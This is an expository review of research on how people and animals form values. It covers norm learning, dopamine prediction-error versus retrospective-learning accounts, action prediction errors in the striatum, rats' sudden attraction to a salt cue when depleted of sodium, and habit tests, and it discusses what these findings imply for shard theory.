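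In *A Goal-Centric Outlook on Learning* (2023), Molinaro and Collins review evidence that a goal affects which features of a situation people notice and which actions they consider, as well as which outcomes they find rewarding. Most theories of learning take the goal as given and don't explain how people choose it. Molinaro and Collins later found that people learn less well when they have more possible goals to track, but do better when a simple rule picks out the goals. They propose that, with enough practice, people store such a rule in long-term memory and then apply it automatically. If so, a goal that starts as an instruction could end up working much like a learned reward.

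### The same rewards, different values

Two people can learn different things from exactly the same rewards. Suppose Nadia and Leo are twins who always do things together. Over a week, they get the following reactions, where 1 is warm praise and 0 is no reaction.

| What the twins did | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Tidied up at their grandmother's | 1 |
| Shared sweets at their grandmother's | 1 |
| Tidied up at home | 0 |
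| Shared sweets at home | 0 |

Nadia sorts these events by place. Her average is 1 for her grandmother's house and 0 for home, so she looks forward to visits. Leo sorts them by activity. His average is 0.5 for tidying and 0.5 for sharing, so he becomes moderately keen on both, wherever he is. A researcher who recorded only the praise could not tell which twin would share sweets at school.

Any model of reinforcement learning needs such a division of the world into situations and actions, because it can attach predicted reward only to the categories it has. In a laboratory task, the researcher usually supplies these categories. In ordinary life, people have to supply their own, many of which they learn from others. If the grandmother says "how kind of you to share", she praises Nadia and tells her what the praise is for.

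A way of dividing up options can also outlast the value that produced it. Someone who gave up a low-carbohydrate diet years ago, and now thinks it was silly, may still open a menu and ask herself "pasta or something lighter?" Part of her old value still influences what she orders, since a person who asked "hot or cold?" would often order a different dish.

Pope and Turner can accept most of this, because they already think that reward strengthens different thoughts in people with different world models. But it limits how much reward alone can explain, since a complete record of Nadia's and Leo's rewards would not be enough to predict their values.

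### Norms and the sense of should

Norms are rules about what a group allows, requires or forbids, and children learn many of them from other people. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that humans inherit mental machinery specialised for detecting norms, obeying them and punishing people who break them. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) argues that genes supply only general-purpose learning, and that children acquire the specialised machinery from the people around them. She calls this machinery a "cognitive gadget", a way of thinking that people learn from their culture, much as they learn to read.

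In her account, norm-following starts with ordinary reward. A Victorian child stands up when an adult enters the room because this brings smiles and attention. With repetition, standing up becomes a habit, and the feeling of doing it has so often come with smiles that it becomes rewarding too, so the child enjoys standing up for its own sake. At this stage, neither following nor enforcing a norm involves a rule. Children enforce norms by being less friendly to anyone whose unfamiliar behaviour makes them uncomfortable.

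Later, children notice that other people's reactions depend on what those people expect. Through conversation, they learn to reason and talk about what is allowed and required. This changes how they experience their feelings. A vague unease at not having helped becomes guilt, because the child now has a rule that explains it.

Several findings support the first part of the account. Learning that other people share one's opinion of a face or a piece of music activates the brain's reward system, as food or money does. Children and adults also confuse what is common with what is right. In one study, children aged 4 to 13 who heard that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to something else, saying things such as "that's not allowed". This confusion should be less likely if people learned right and wrong through a mechanism specialized for moral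 rules. In economic games, people who have lived under institutions that punish meanness give more, but they are no more likely to punish others who give little. Their giving looks more like a rewarded habit than the result of a new belief that giving is right.

The evidence that children learn the explicit part from others is mostly correlational. Children whose parents use more words like "must" and "should" also use more of them, and teenagers who have better conversations about moral questions later reason about them in more developed ways. Shared genes or general verbal ability could explain some of this. Heyes presents her account as a framework for testing and suggests some experiments. One would test why children aged 18 months to 3 years often protest when a puppet handles an object differently from an adult they have just watched. If reward learning is responsible, children who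 are first rewarded for doing the opposite of what adults do should protest when the puppet copies the adult.

Heyes also reinterprets the research on specialised learning. She accepts that rats connect illness with taste more readily than with lights and noise, but argues that evolution produced this difference by changing what animals notice and what motivates them. In her view, the learning process is the same whatever the animal is learning.

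In *The Sense of Should* (2021), Theriault, Young and Barrett explain why people often feel obliged to do what others expect even when they have no reputation to gain. They start from the premise that wrong predictions make the brain use more energy. Other people are among the hardest things to predict. For example, someone who faces the back wall of a lift makes the other passengers uneasy and can no longer be sure how those passengers will act. Doing what others expect keeps them predictable and saves the effort of adjusting to them. People feel the urge to avoid this effort as a sense that they should conform.

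Byrnes's Approval Reward would explain the same feeling by imagined disapproval. The two explanations make different predictions when breaking an expectation would please people, for instance when someone is about to give a friend an unexpectedly generous present. Theriault and colleagues' account implies some discomfort even then, whereas a desire for approval should make the giver eager. Their account also depends on everyday social surprises using enough energy to shape behaviour, which is difficult to measure.

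### Why care what others expect?

A child can work out what her father wants without caring about it, and the teaching experiments don't explain why she would care. Ho and colleagues assume that a learner who reads feedback as a signal is also motivated to do what is correct, and the programmers built this motivation into the simulated dogs. The researchers also acknowledge that praise and punishment can't be arbitrary signals. If they were, a teacher could just as well use shocks to mean "right" and biscuits to mean "wrong", but hardly anyone would find that natural.

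Reinforcement theorists can reply that the wish to understand and meet other people's expectations needs an origin too, and that innate social reward, such as Approval Reward, is a good candidate. Even Heyes, who gives culture a large role, thinks that genes made humans more sensitive to social rewards than their primate ancestors were. On this view, the child infers what her father wants, and she cares about it because of reward. Theriault and colleagues offer a different origin, but if surprise is unpleasant in itself, that unpleasantness is also innate and works like a penalty.

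The reply explains the wish itself well, but is less convincing about everything the wish leads to. Suppose two girls are equally eager to please their parents, and one grows up among vegetarians and the other among hunters. Reward may explain why both listened, but what their parents told them explains most of the difference in their views on eating meat. A single conversation could have been enough, without reward strengthening the right thoughts hundreds of times.

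The innate part might instead be a tendency to adopt the tastes of healthy and successful adults, rather than a reward for pleasing people. Ho and colleagues suggest that natural selection could favour children who do this. A girl who sees such adults relishing avocados would come to like them too, whether or not anyone praised her for eating them. They point out that many people learn to love the burn of chilli peppers, but that rats are extremely difficult to train to like it, even though they learn very well from reward. But social reward may affect people more strongly than it affects rats, and that alone could explain the difference.

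Studying people who understand others' intentions well but get little reward from their company would be a better test. If these people adopted their parents' values as readily as anyone else, it would be hard to argue that social reward is what makes children care.

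## Does dopamine carry the teaching signal?

If reward helps form values, something in the brain must strengthen whatever led to the reward. Dopamine is the main candidate. The learning rule from the chocolate example has a physical basis if the activity of dopamine neurons follows the prediction error. If their activity follows something else, reward could still shape values, but different experiences might matter most.

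### From recording to causing

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from dopamine neurons in macaques with the prediction errors of reinforcement learning theory. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of the neurons fired almost exactly as the theory predicted. Their firing increased after an unexpected reward or a cue that signaled a reward, did not change after a fully expected reward, and dropped when an expected reward failed to arrive. Researchers have since found the same pattern in other species and with other methods.

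Recordings can't show that dopamine causes learning, so researchers test this with optogenetics, making chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switching them on or off through an optical fibre. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues combined this method with an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a tone means sugar, and a light then starts to come on with the tone, the rat learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the sugar and the error is 1 − 1 = 0. They found that stimulating the dopamine neurons was enough to restore the missing learning, as if the stimulation had supplied the error. Other researchers found that briefly inhibiting these neurons had the effect of a negative error. Dudman reports in *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* that stimulation at the time of reward can be enough to start and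 maintain reward-seeking.

This is strong evidence that bursts of dopamine can produce learning, but weaker evidence that they do so by signalling an error in predicted reward. A signal that marked an event as something to learn about could have much the same effect.

### A circuit that computes surprise

Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard has looked for the circuit that calculates the prediction error. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) avoided natural rewards, which start learning processes all over the brain. Instead, they used light in mice to stimulate the fibres that carry dopamine to part of the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum. They adjusted the strength of the stimulation to match the dopamine response to a drop of water. Stimulation followed one odour on three trials out of four, and nothing followed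 a second odour.

Over days of training, the five mice developed the expected signs of a prediction error. Dopamine rose at the first odour, responded less to stimulation that the odour had predicted, and dipped when the stimulation didn't come. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein showed no such changes. But the learned responses were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. The researchers suggest this may be because they stimulated only a small area on one side of the brain, or because natural rewards involve something that the stimulation lacked.

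After training, a class of striatal neurons called D1 neurons also responded more strongly to the first odour and stayed active while the mouse waited, as expected if they encode a prediction. The researchers then tested the connection from D1 neurons back to dopamine neurons in mice that had learned nothing about the odours. They stimulated the D1 neurons in seven patterns, including steady trains of pulses and gradual ramps. Dopamine rose briefly when D1 activity jumped, settled slightly below its normal level while the activity held steady, and dipped when the activity stopped.

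The error formula gives the same sequence. With no reward, the error is the discounted next prediction minus the current one. If D1 activity represents the prediction and the discount factor is 0.9, a jump from 0 to 1 gives an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. While the prediction stays at 1, the error is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. When it falls back to 0, the error is −1. The initial burst was surprising because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to. Other neurons probably reverse the effect before it reaches the dopamine neurons.

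The circuit also seems to matter for real rewards. In mice trained with water, silencing the same part of the striatum made dopamine neurons respond much more strongly to water that an odour had predicted, but no more strongly to water that came without warning. The mice still drank, but their dopamine neurons reacted as though the water were less expected.

Genes therefore appear to build the circuit that calculates surprise, and experience supplies the predictions it uses. All sides in the dispute over values can accept this, since even shard theory needs innate learning rules. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports two reservations from other researchers. Kauê Costa would like evidence that the stimulation changes mice's choices as well as their facial movements. Nathaniel Daw points out that nobody yet knows how the brain determines how much a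 reward is worth. Byrnes and shard theorists disagree about this question, and a circuit that calculates errors does not answer it.

### Looking back from the reward

Researchers in Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco think prediction error is the wrong description of what dopamine signals. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose that animals learn by starting from the reward and looking back for its likely cause.

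Suppose a child hears the doorbell 20 times in a month. Four times it is her grandmother, who brings chocolate, and the child gets no other chocolate. Looking forward, the bell leads to chocolate 20% of the time. Looking back, the bell came before every piece. The child can store the second figure and calculate the first when she needs it:

chance of chocolate after a bell = share of chocolates that followed a bell × (chocolates ÷ bells) = 1 × (4 ÷ 20) = 0.2

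This saves work because she needs to search her memory only when chocolate arrives, instead of making a forecast after every noise in the house. In the model, dopamine marks an event whose cause is worth learning. The event may be a reward or something that has come to signal one.

The two theories often predict the same dopamine responses, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests to separate them. In one, mice new to the experiment received drops of sugar solution at random, about 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the dopamine response should shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse, although they had licked up the sugar eagerly from the first drop.

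In another test, mice had learned that sugar came 3 seconds after a tone, and the researchers permanently lengthened the wait to 9 seconds. The mice soon adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone barely changed. A prediction error should have shrunk because the reward was now further off. When the researchers stopped giving sugar after the tone, the mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the tone continued to produce a dopamine response well after that. The looking-back model easily explains this persistence, because in that model the mice update their record of what comes before a reward only when they receive one.

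### Fewer rewards, more learning from each

The same model predicts that if rewards come ten times less often, each one must count for ten times as much for the animal to learn from the same stretch of its past. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thirsty mice that heard a quarter-second tone and then got a drop of sugar solution. The groups differed only in the gap before the next tone. A mouse counted as having learned once it began to lick reliably at the tone.

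| Gap between pairings | Mice | Pairings per day | Pairings needed to learn | Gap × pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6 | 100 | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 19 | 50 | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 6 | 11 | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 19 | 6 | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 5 | 2 | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The averages leave out three mice that never learned. For gaps between 30 seconds and 10 minutes, the total time needed to learn was practically constant, so mice with 10-minute gaps learned as quickly as mice with 60-second gaps, from a tenth as many pairings. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 pairings with 60-second gaps and after 3.6 with 10-minute gaps. The rule failed for one-hour gaps, where it predicted that mice would learn in 1.3 pairings and they took nearly three times as many. Learning to fear a tone that came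 before a shock scaled the same way when the researchers tripled the gap.

Burke and colleagues checked several simpler explanations, including that six rewards a day are more exciting than fifty and that the mice benefit from more nights' sleep per reward. But 18 mice that got only six pairings a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per pairing as those that got fifty. Leaving another group in the apparatus for 55 minutes after their six pairings didn't help either. Giving a further group extra drops of chocolate milk between the sugar rewards slowed learning only slightly, to 12 pairings. If all rewards counted alike, those mice should have needed about 27. Learning speed seems to depend mostly on the time between rewards of the same kind.

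A tone gives a mouse a lot of information about when sugar will come if sugar is rare, but very little if sugar comes all the time. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found that the amount of this information predicts how fast and how thoroughly animals learn. Burke and colleagues' rule differs in that it depends only on the time between rewards, but both are hard to reconcile with the idea that each pairing adds a fixed amount of learning.

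The spacing result counts against standard versions of the prediction-error theory, in which researchers choose the learning rate to fit the data. It does not exclude a theory that keeps the error and explains the rate separately, because the prediction-error formula does not specify what the rate should be. When Burke and colleagues put their own scaling rule into a prediction-error model, it fitted the behaviour approximately, though it still needed more total time at longer gaps and did not match the dopamine responses late in training. The looking-back model fitted better and gave a reason for the rule. Dopamine itself may adjust the rate, which is how Coddington (2023) interprets experiments on mice learning to collect rewards.

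### The defence of prediction error

The fullest experimental reply to the looking-back model, also from Uchida's laboratory, came out before the spacing result and doesn't address it. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught mice that one odour led to water 75% of the time. Six mice then continued as before, eleven got extra water without warning, and twelve got the same extra water after a new odour. In both groups with extra water, only half of all rewards followed the original odour, so a mouse that only looked back from its rewards should have lost confidence in that odour.

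Unannounced extra water made the mice lick less at the original odour and greatly reduced their dopamine response. When a new odour announced the extra water, licking stayed the same and the dopamine response fell much less. Prediction error may explain the difference. If extra water arrives without warning, a mouse comes to expect some water all the time, so the original odour raises its expectations by less. If another odour announces the extra water, the mouse can expect little until it smells one of the odours.

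The explanation works only if mice divide up the time between odours in a particular way. A simple version of the theory, in which mice have no expectations between trials, predicts no change in either group. A version in which mice time everything perfectly predicts a fall in both. Qian and colleagues built a version that fits the results, and neural networks trained on prediction errors developed similar representations on their own. Still, because researchers must choose a representation, the theory has a good deal of freedom to fit different results. The same difficulty arose with the twins who drew different lessons from the same praise.

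The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a commentary from the prediction-error side, cites evidence that dopamine briefly rose when researchers suddenly moved mice closer to a reward in virtual reality and briefly fell when they moved them further away. A signal of changing predictions should behave this way, but the looking-back model does not naturally produce this pattern. The commentary also argues that Jeong and colleagues tested only fairly simple prediction-error models.

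Namboodiri's group replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) that Qian's mice may have come to treat the two water odours as alike. All the announced water would then still have followed "an odour", which would protect the original odour's association with water. This is plausible, but it means their model needs an extra assumption to fit the result, just as the rival model needs a particular choice of representation.

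Their new experiments provide stronger evidence. Mice first learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar half the time. One group then heard A without sugar until they stopped responding. When sugar returned, they relearned A within a few trials, so they had evidently kept the memory. A second group also heard A without sugar, but in between they got sugar after B. These mice relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never did. Switching off dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived prevented this loss. A third group started getting sugar after B only once the sessions with A had ended, more than two days after they had stopped responding to A. They too relearned A more slowly than B. The looking-back model predicted this result, which is hard to explain if animals revise the meaning of A only when they hear A.

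The dispute is unresolved. One prediction-error model did reproduce the difference between the first two groups, and Namboodiri told Mesa that the Harvard circuit does not "totally rule out" his own model. For human values, it matters that both sides give dopamine at the time of reward a central role in learning, though they disagree about what would undo that learning. If children learn as the mice did, a child who gets attention for whining may be quick to start again after a week of being ignored, but slower if she got plenty of attention for other things that week.

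### Actions that strengthen themselves

Dopamine teaches animals to predict reward. In the tail of the striatum, the region at its back, a different signal seems to strengthen actions simply because the animal has performed them.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right for water depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. Mice learned more slowly and never performed as well if the researchers first destroyed the tail of the striatum or the dopamine neurons that supply it. Dopamine in the tail rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, but hardly responded to the water.

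The researchers propose that this signal is an action prediction error:

error = action taken − how strongly the situation predicted that action

Suppose a student walks into a new classroom and happens to sit by the window. The action counts as 1 and the prediction was 0, so the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction that the student will sit by the window in that room rises to 0.5. It rises to 0.75 after a second lesson in the same seat and 0.875 after a third. These numbers are the same as in the chocolate table, but here the habit grows without a reward, even if the student doesn't enjoy the seat.

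Several results fit this idea. The signal in the tail shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in how fast or how far they turned did not explain the decline. The signal was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the signal grew again, even though the movement was the same. Making the water reward bigger or smaller than expected had no detectable effect on the signal in the tail, though it changed dopamine in the lower striatum in the usual way.

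To test causation, the researchers also stimulated dopamine in the tail of the striatum as a mouse made its choice, which made the mouse more likely to choose that side in later trials. Stimulating dopamine there at the time of the outcome did not have this effect, and neither did stimulating it in the lower striatum during the choice.

An animal that learned only by repetition would repeat its mistakes, and in the researchers' model this signal can't produce reward-guided learning on its own. They think the animal first learns the right action from reward, and repetition then makes it stable. In *Action prediction error*, an earlier version of the paper, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues say this might be useful because it is easier to remember what one usually does in a situation than the value of every option. People also tend to fall back on habits when their minds are busy.

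Other work suggests that dopamine in the tail has more than one role. *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit* (Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine there carries a prediction error while male mice learn that a cue means danger. Inhibiting this signal weakened the learning, and exciting it strengthened the learning. Danger is not neutral, so not everything dopamine does in the tail should be treated as repetition. But the finding doesn't explain why the signal in Greenstreet's task followed choices and did not depend on the amount of water.

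This complicates shard theory. If repetition can strengthen a heuristic, some of what Pope and Turner call values are strong because of how often a person has done something. A boy whose parents make him say grace every evening might become a man who feels uneasy starting a meal without it, even if nobody ever praised him for saying it. Reward could still explain why his parents insisted and why he complied, but not why the habit got stronger each year.

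Repetition explains much less about values in the ordinary sense. A person can brush their teeth in the same order for forty years without caring about the order. The experiment shows how a choice can become automatic, but not how anyone comes to think that choice is important.

### Learning facts that bring no reward

Animals also learn about things that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, such as which sound usually follows which. In shard theory, this kind of learning needs no reward. Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value*, review the evidence that dopamine takes part in it as well as in learning from reward. If it does, researchers can't use dopamine as a marker for value learning alone.

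In sensory preconditioning, a rat first hears two neutral sounds, one after the other. Later, the second sound is paired with food. If the rat then expects food when it hears the first sound, it must have linked the two sounds before either predicted food. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum during this procedure (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, 2025). Dopamine tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as the reward.

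That result is a correlation, but other experiments interfere with dopamine directly. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, gave rats a reward first and a cue afterwards, so the cue came too late to predict the reward. Animals still learn how such a cue relates to that particular reward. When the researchers inhibited dopamine neurons as the cue appeared, this learning disappeared. Control experiments indicated that the cue had not become unpleasant or easy to ignore. The researchers conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal rather than a signal of value.

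If dopamine also helps to build the world model, then showing that it was involved in forming a value would not show that reward was. For example, dopamine could help a person learn a surprising fact about malaria, and that fact could lead them to support a charity. Similarly, the reward-like brain responses to abstract goal images might mean that an instruction had turned the images into rewards, or only that the images were informative.

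### From seconds in mice to years in people

Nearly all the causal evidence comes from mice and rats that learned about odours, tones and nose pokes, usually within days or weeks. Shard theory requires that a burst of dopamine can strengthen a thought, but nobody has shown this. Some people who take drugs that act on dopamine start to gamble compulsively, so the dopamine system can affect what people want. But these drugs act for hours, so they mimic a brief error signal poorly.

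The size of the discount is another obstacle. Campbell and colleagues estimated a discount factor of about 0.53 per second for their circuit, and another group estimated about 0.9. At 0.53, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.2% as much as an immediate one, and at 0.9 the same drop takes a minute. The chain of learned reinforcers in the chocolate example had no discounting. With a discount, each second reduces the credit, however many links the chain has. Other circuits may discount less, and the estimates for the upper striatum were somewhat closer to 1, though not significantly so. Even so, it is hard to see how such a chain could connect a student's decision to revise in March with an exam result in August.

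If imagining the result is itself rewarding, as Byrnes supposes when he explains pride, the reward comes within a second of the decision and the discount for delay hardly matters. Reward would still be a cause, but the explanation would depend mostly on the person's world model, which has to connect the revision with the result.

If the spacing rule also held for the imagined approval in Byrnes's account, frequent small rewards would teach no more than a few well-spaced ones, and a rare compliment from a distant father might have more effect than daily praise from an affectionate one. No one has tested this in children, and in mice the rule was already starting to fail when rewards came an hour apart.

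## Can wants change without new reward?

If human values were stored results of past reward, like the prediction from the chime in the chocolate example, only new experience of reward could change them. Researchers can test this in rats using salt. Animals can't live without sodium, but laboratory rats get plenty in their food and almost never run short. Researchers can therefore make a rat need sodium for the first time and see whether its wants change before it can learn from any new reward.

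### A lever that comes before salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats that each had a thin tube leading into the mouth. When a metal lever slid out of one wall with a sound, the tube delivered water three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers did not affect what the tube delivered. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

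The researchers then injected two drugs that mimic the effects of severe sodium shortage. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change and they went on ignoring the third, so the drugs had not just made them chew whatever was in reach.

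Later that day, the rats tasted the salt water again and reacted as though it were pleasant. Tasting it did not make the lever more attractive. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever had lost much of its attraction. The rats had drunk weaker salt water in the meantime, so the loss is less convincing evidence of change without learning than the original reversal.

Twelve rats is a small group, and Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the sugar lever may have helped, because the rats could learn from it that levers can be attractive. But they couldn't have learned from it to approach the salt lever and ignore the third lever. In earlier experiments, sodium-depleted rats drank more of an almond or banana flavour that had once come with salt.

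### The state-rescaling equation

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, keep the usual formula for predicted reward but adjust its reward term for the state of the body at the moment the animal meets the cue:

pull of the cue = adjusted reward + discount × next prediction

The adjustment depends on a positive number, κ (kappa), which is 1 when the body is in the same state as during training, above 1 when a need has grown and below 1 when it has shrunk. The adjusted reward is κ × reward in one version of the model and reward + log κ in the other.

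Suppose training has left a rat with a stored reward of −1.3 for the salt lever, the value Zhang and colleagues use in their simulation. Nothing follows the salt, so the next prediction is 0. The table uses natural logarithms.

| κ | Adding: −1.3 + log κ | Multiplying: −1.3 × κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −0.61 | −2.6 |
| 4 | +0.09 | −5.2 |
| 5 | +0.31 | −6.5 |

With addition, the lever becomes attractive once κ passes about 3.7, while with multiplication it becomes more repulsive as κ rises. Neither version changes the stored value of −1.3, so the repulsion can return when the body recovers.

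Multiplication works well for hunger, which makes good food more attractive without making bad food good. It can reverse a value's sign only if κ is negative, which also reverses the order of preference. Suppose three soups are worth 3, 2 and 1 to someone who then falls ill and starts to dislike soup. Multiplying by −1 gives −3, −2 and −1, so the favourite becomes the worst. Subtracting 4 gives −1, −2 and −3, so the favourite is still the least bad, which Zhang and colleagues consider more realistic.

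The equation doesn't set the size of κ, so a researcher has to choose a value large enough to produce the reversal. κ must also be large for the salt lever but 1 for the sugar lever. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that this requires the rat to have learned what each lever predicts, as well as how good or bad it is. If a fourth lever had come before a bitter taste that the rats disliked just as much, a brain that had stored only −1.3 for both the salt and bitter levers could not have determined which value a sodium shortage should raise.

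The rats' reaction to the lever was therefore not purely cached, although many theorists had assumed that simple conditioned reactions are. Planning from memory would not have produced the reversal either, because the rats had only bad memories of that taste.

### Where the new want comes from

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes proposes that genes supply the missing rule. The lever sets off a learned prediction of salt, which reaches the steering subsystem whatever state the rat is in. Innate circuits respond to that prediction with aversion if the rat has enough sodium and with attraction if it is short of sodium. Sodium shortage can kill, so it makes sense for animals to have this rule before they need it.

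Other wants depend on experience. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine let hungry rats press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when the animals were thirsty but not hungry, with neither the lever nor the chain delivering anything. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more than they pulled the chain.

Byrnes thinks the results may differ because the salt lever was closer to its reward. That lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew. To get sugar water, a rat had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Byrnes proposes that predictions of particular bodily events, such as a salty taste, fade within seconds, while a general sense that a plan is good can spread back over many steps. In one of Balleine's experiments, rats that had trained hungry but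 were now full still pressed the lever often, but they didn't go on to open the flap. The flap may have smelled of food, which could also explain this behavior, but a later study that tested the effect of distance found a similar pattern.

Robinson and Berridge emphasise the cue instead. They think a distinctive cue can become attractive in itself, whereas a decision to act draws on memories of how good the outcome was. A cue that came a full minute before the salt could help distinguish the two explanations. Byrnes would expect little or no reversal, while Robinson and Berridge's account doesn't require the effect to fade so quickly.

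### Reward as the relief of a need

Another approach makes reward itself depend on the body. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) define reward as a reduction in need, much as Juechems and Summerfield define it as a reduction in the distance from a goal. Need grows with the gap between the body's sodium level and its ideal level. Suppose need is the square of the gap, the ideal level is 10 and each drink adds 2. At a level of 4, the reward for a drink is 6² − 4² = 20. At 8 it is 2² − 0² = 4, and at 10 it is 0² − 2² = −4, which makes the same drink a penalty.

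In Duriez and colleagues' model, a rat estimates the benefit of salt from its taste, because it can't measure its sodium level as it swallows. Sodium-depleted rats drink lithium chloride as readily as table salt because the two taste alike to them, even though lithium doesn't relieve the shortage. They avoid potassium chloride. The researchers fitted the model to these choices and then compared its prediction errors with dopamine recordings. Both declined as the rats received more salt, but the main comparison used only five rats. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) also makes the value of salt depend on the body's state, and notes that too much of something good can be harmful.

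In the equations of Duriez and colleagues, the value of an action changes only after the animal has taken it. These equations explain why salt is rewarding to a depleted rat, but not why Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the lever before tasting any. Zhang and colleagues' equation explains the approach but not what determines κ. The two models might be combined if κ depended on the size of the bodily need.

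### What dopamine neurons do when salt becomes good

Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded dopamine neurons in six rats as they drank sugar water or salt water. When the rats had enough sodium, the neurons' activity rose for sugar and fell below normal for salt. When the rats were depleted of sodium, it rose more for salt than for sugar.

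Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) found that dopamine responds to the taste of salt as soon as a rat is depleted of sodium, even without earlier experience, but to a cue for salt only after much training in which the salt is pleasant. Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman (2018), in *Parallels and Overlap*, explain that the cue had no effect on dopamine in rats that had learned about it when their sodium was normal and were then tested while depleted. In rats that had learned while depleted, the cue triggered a strong response, which disappeared when their sodium was normal.

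Robinson and Berridge's rats also learned while their sodium was normal and were tested while depleted, yet the lever attracted them at once. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found more than four times the usual level of a marker of recent activity in a midbrain region with many dopamine neurons. But this region has other kinds of neurons too, and the marker builds up too slowly to show a brief burst. The sudden change in wanting may not depend on bursts of dopamine. When Verharen and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, depleted rats still drank the salt, and the researchers concluded that the change must start elsewhere. But their test measured drinking, so blocking dopamine might still make a cue less attractive.

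Familiar bodily states seem to affect dopamine more directly. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, 2016), rats ate or drank their fill of one reward and then chose between food and sugar water. The dopamine signal for the reward they had just had fell quickly and recovered when the rats were hungry again.

### Making the food unwanted

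In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Dickinson developed the standard test of whether an animal's actions rely on cached results. They trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets away from the lever. When the rats could press the lever again, it produced no pellets, so they could learn nothing new from pressing it. A rat that presses because it expects pellets should now press less, while one that relies on the stored results of past presses should keep pressing as before, at least for a while.

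Adams found that moderately trained rats, which had earned only 100 pellets, pressed less, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Psychologists call this persistent responding a habit.

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain computes both a cached and a model-based estimate and relies on whichever is less uncertain. The model-based estimate makes good use of limited experience, but working through many steps introduces errors. The cached estimate takes no effort to look up but needs a lot of experience to become accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that the model-based estimate always has an uncertainty of 0.2, and the cached estimate has an uncertainty of 2 ÷ √n after n experiences. After 25 experiences the cached uncertainty is 0.4, so the brain plans. After 100 the two are equal, and after 400 the cached uncertainty is 0.1, so the brain acts from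 habit. An action one step from the food requires less working out, so it should stay flexible for longer. This fits the finding that rats stop opening the flap before they stop pressing the lever.

Dayan and Berridge suggest that some apparent habits may instead be plans with a vague goal. Over long training, a rat's expectation of one particular pellet might blur into an expectation of "tasty food", so making the pellet disgusting would do little to stop the rat from pressing. A person with the same vague expectation might follow a delicious smell down the street without knowing what is cooking. They point out that a newspaper report about unhygienic street food in London could still put that person off, but couldn't change a cached value. The signal that strengthens repeated actions in the tail of the striatum could also make an animal persist, without any stored reward. The test alone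 can therefore show that an animal is insensitive to the change in the food, but not why.

### The search for habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of training in people. Volunteers pressed buttons for two snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but those with three days did not.

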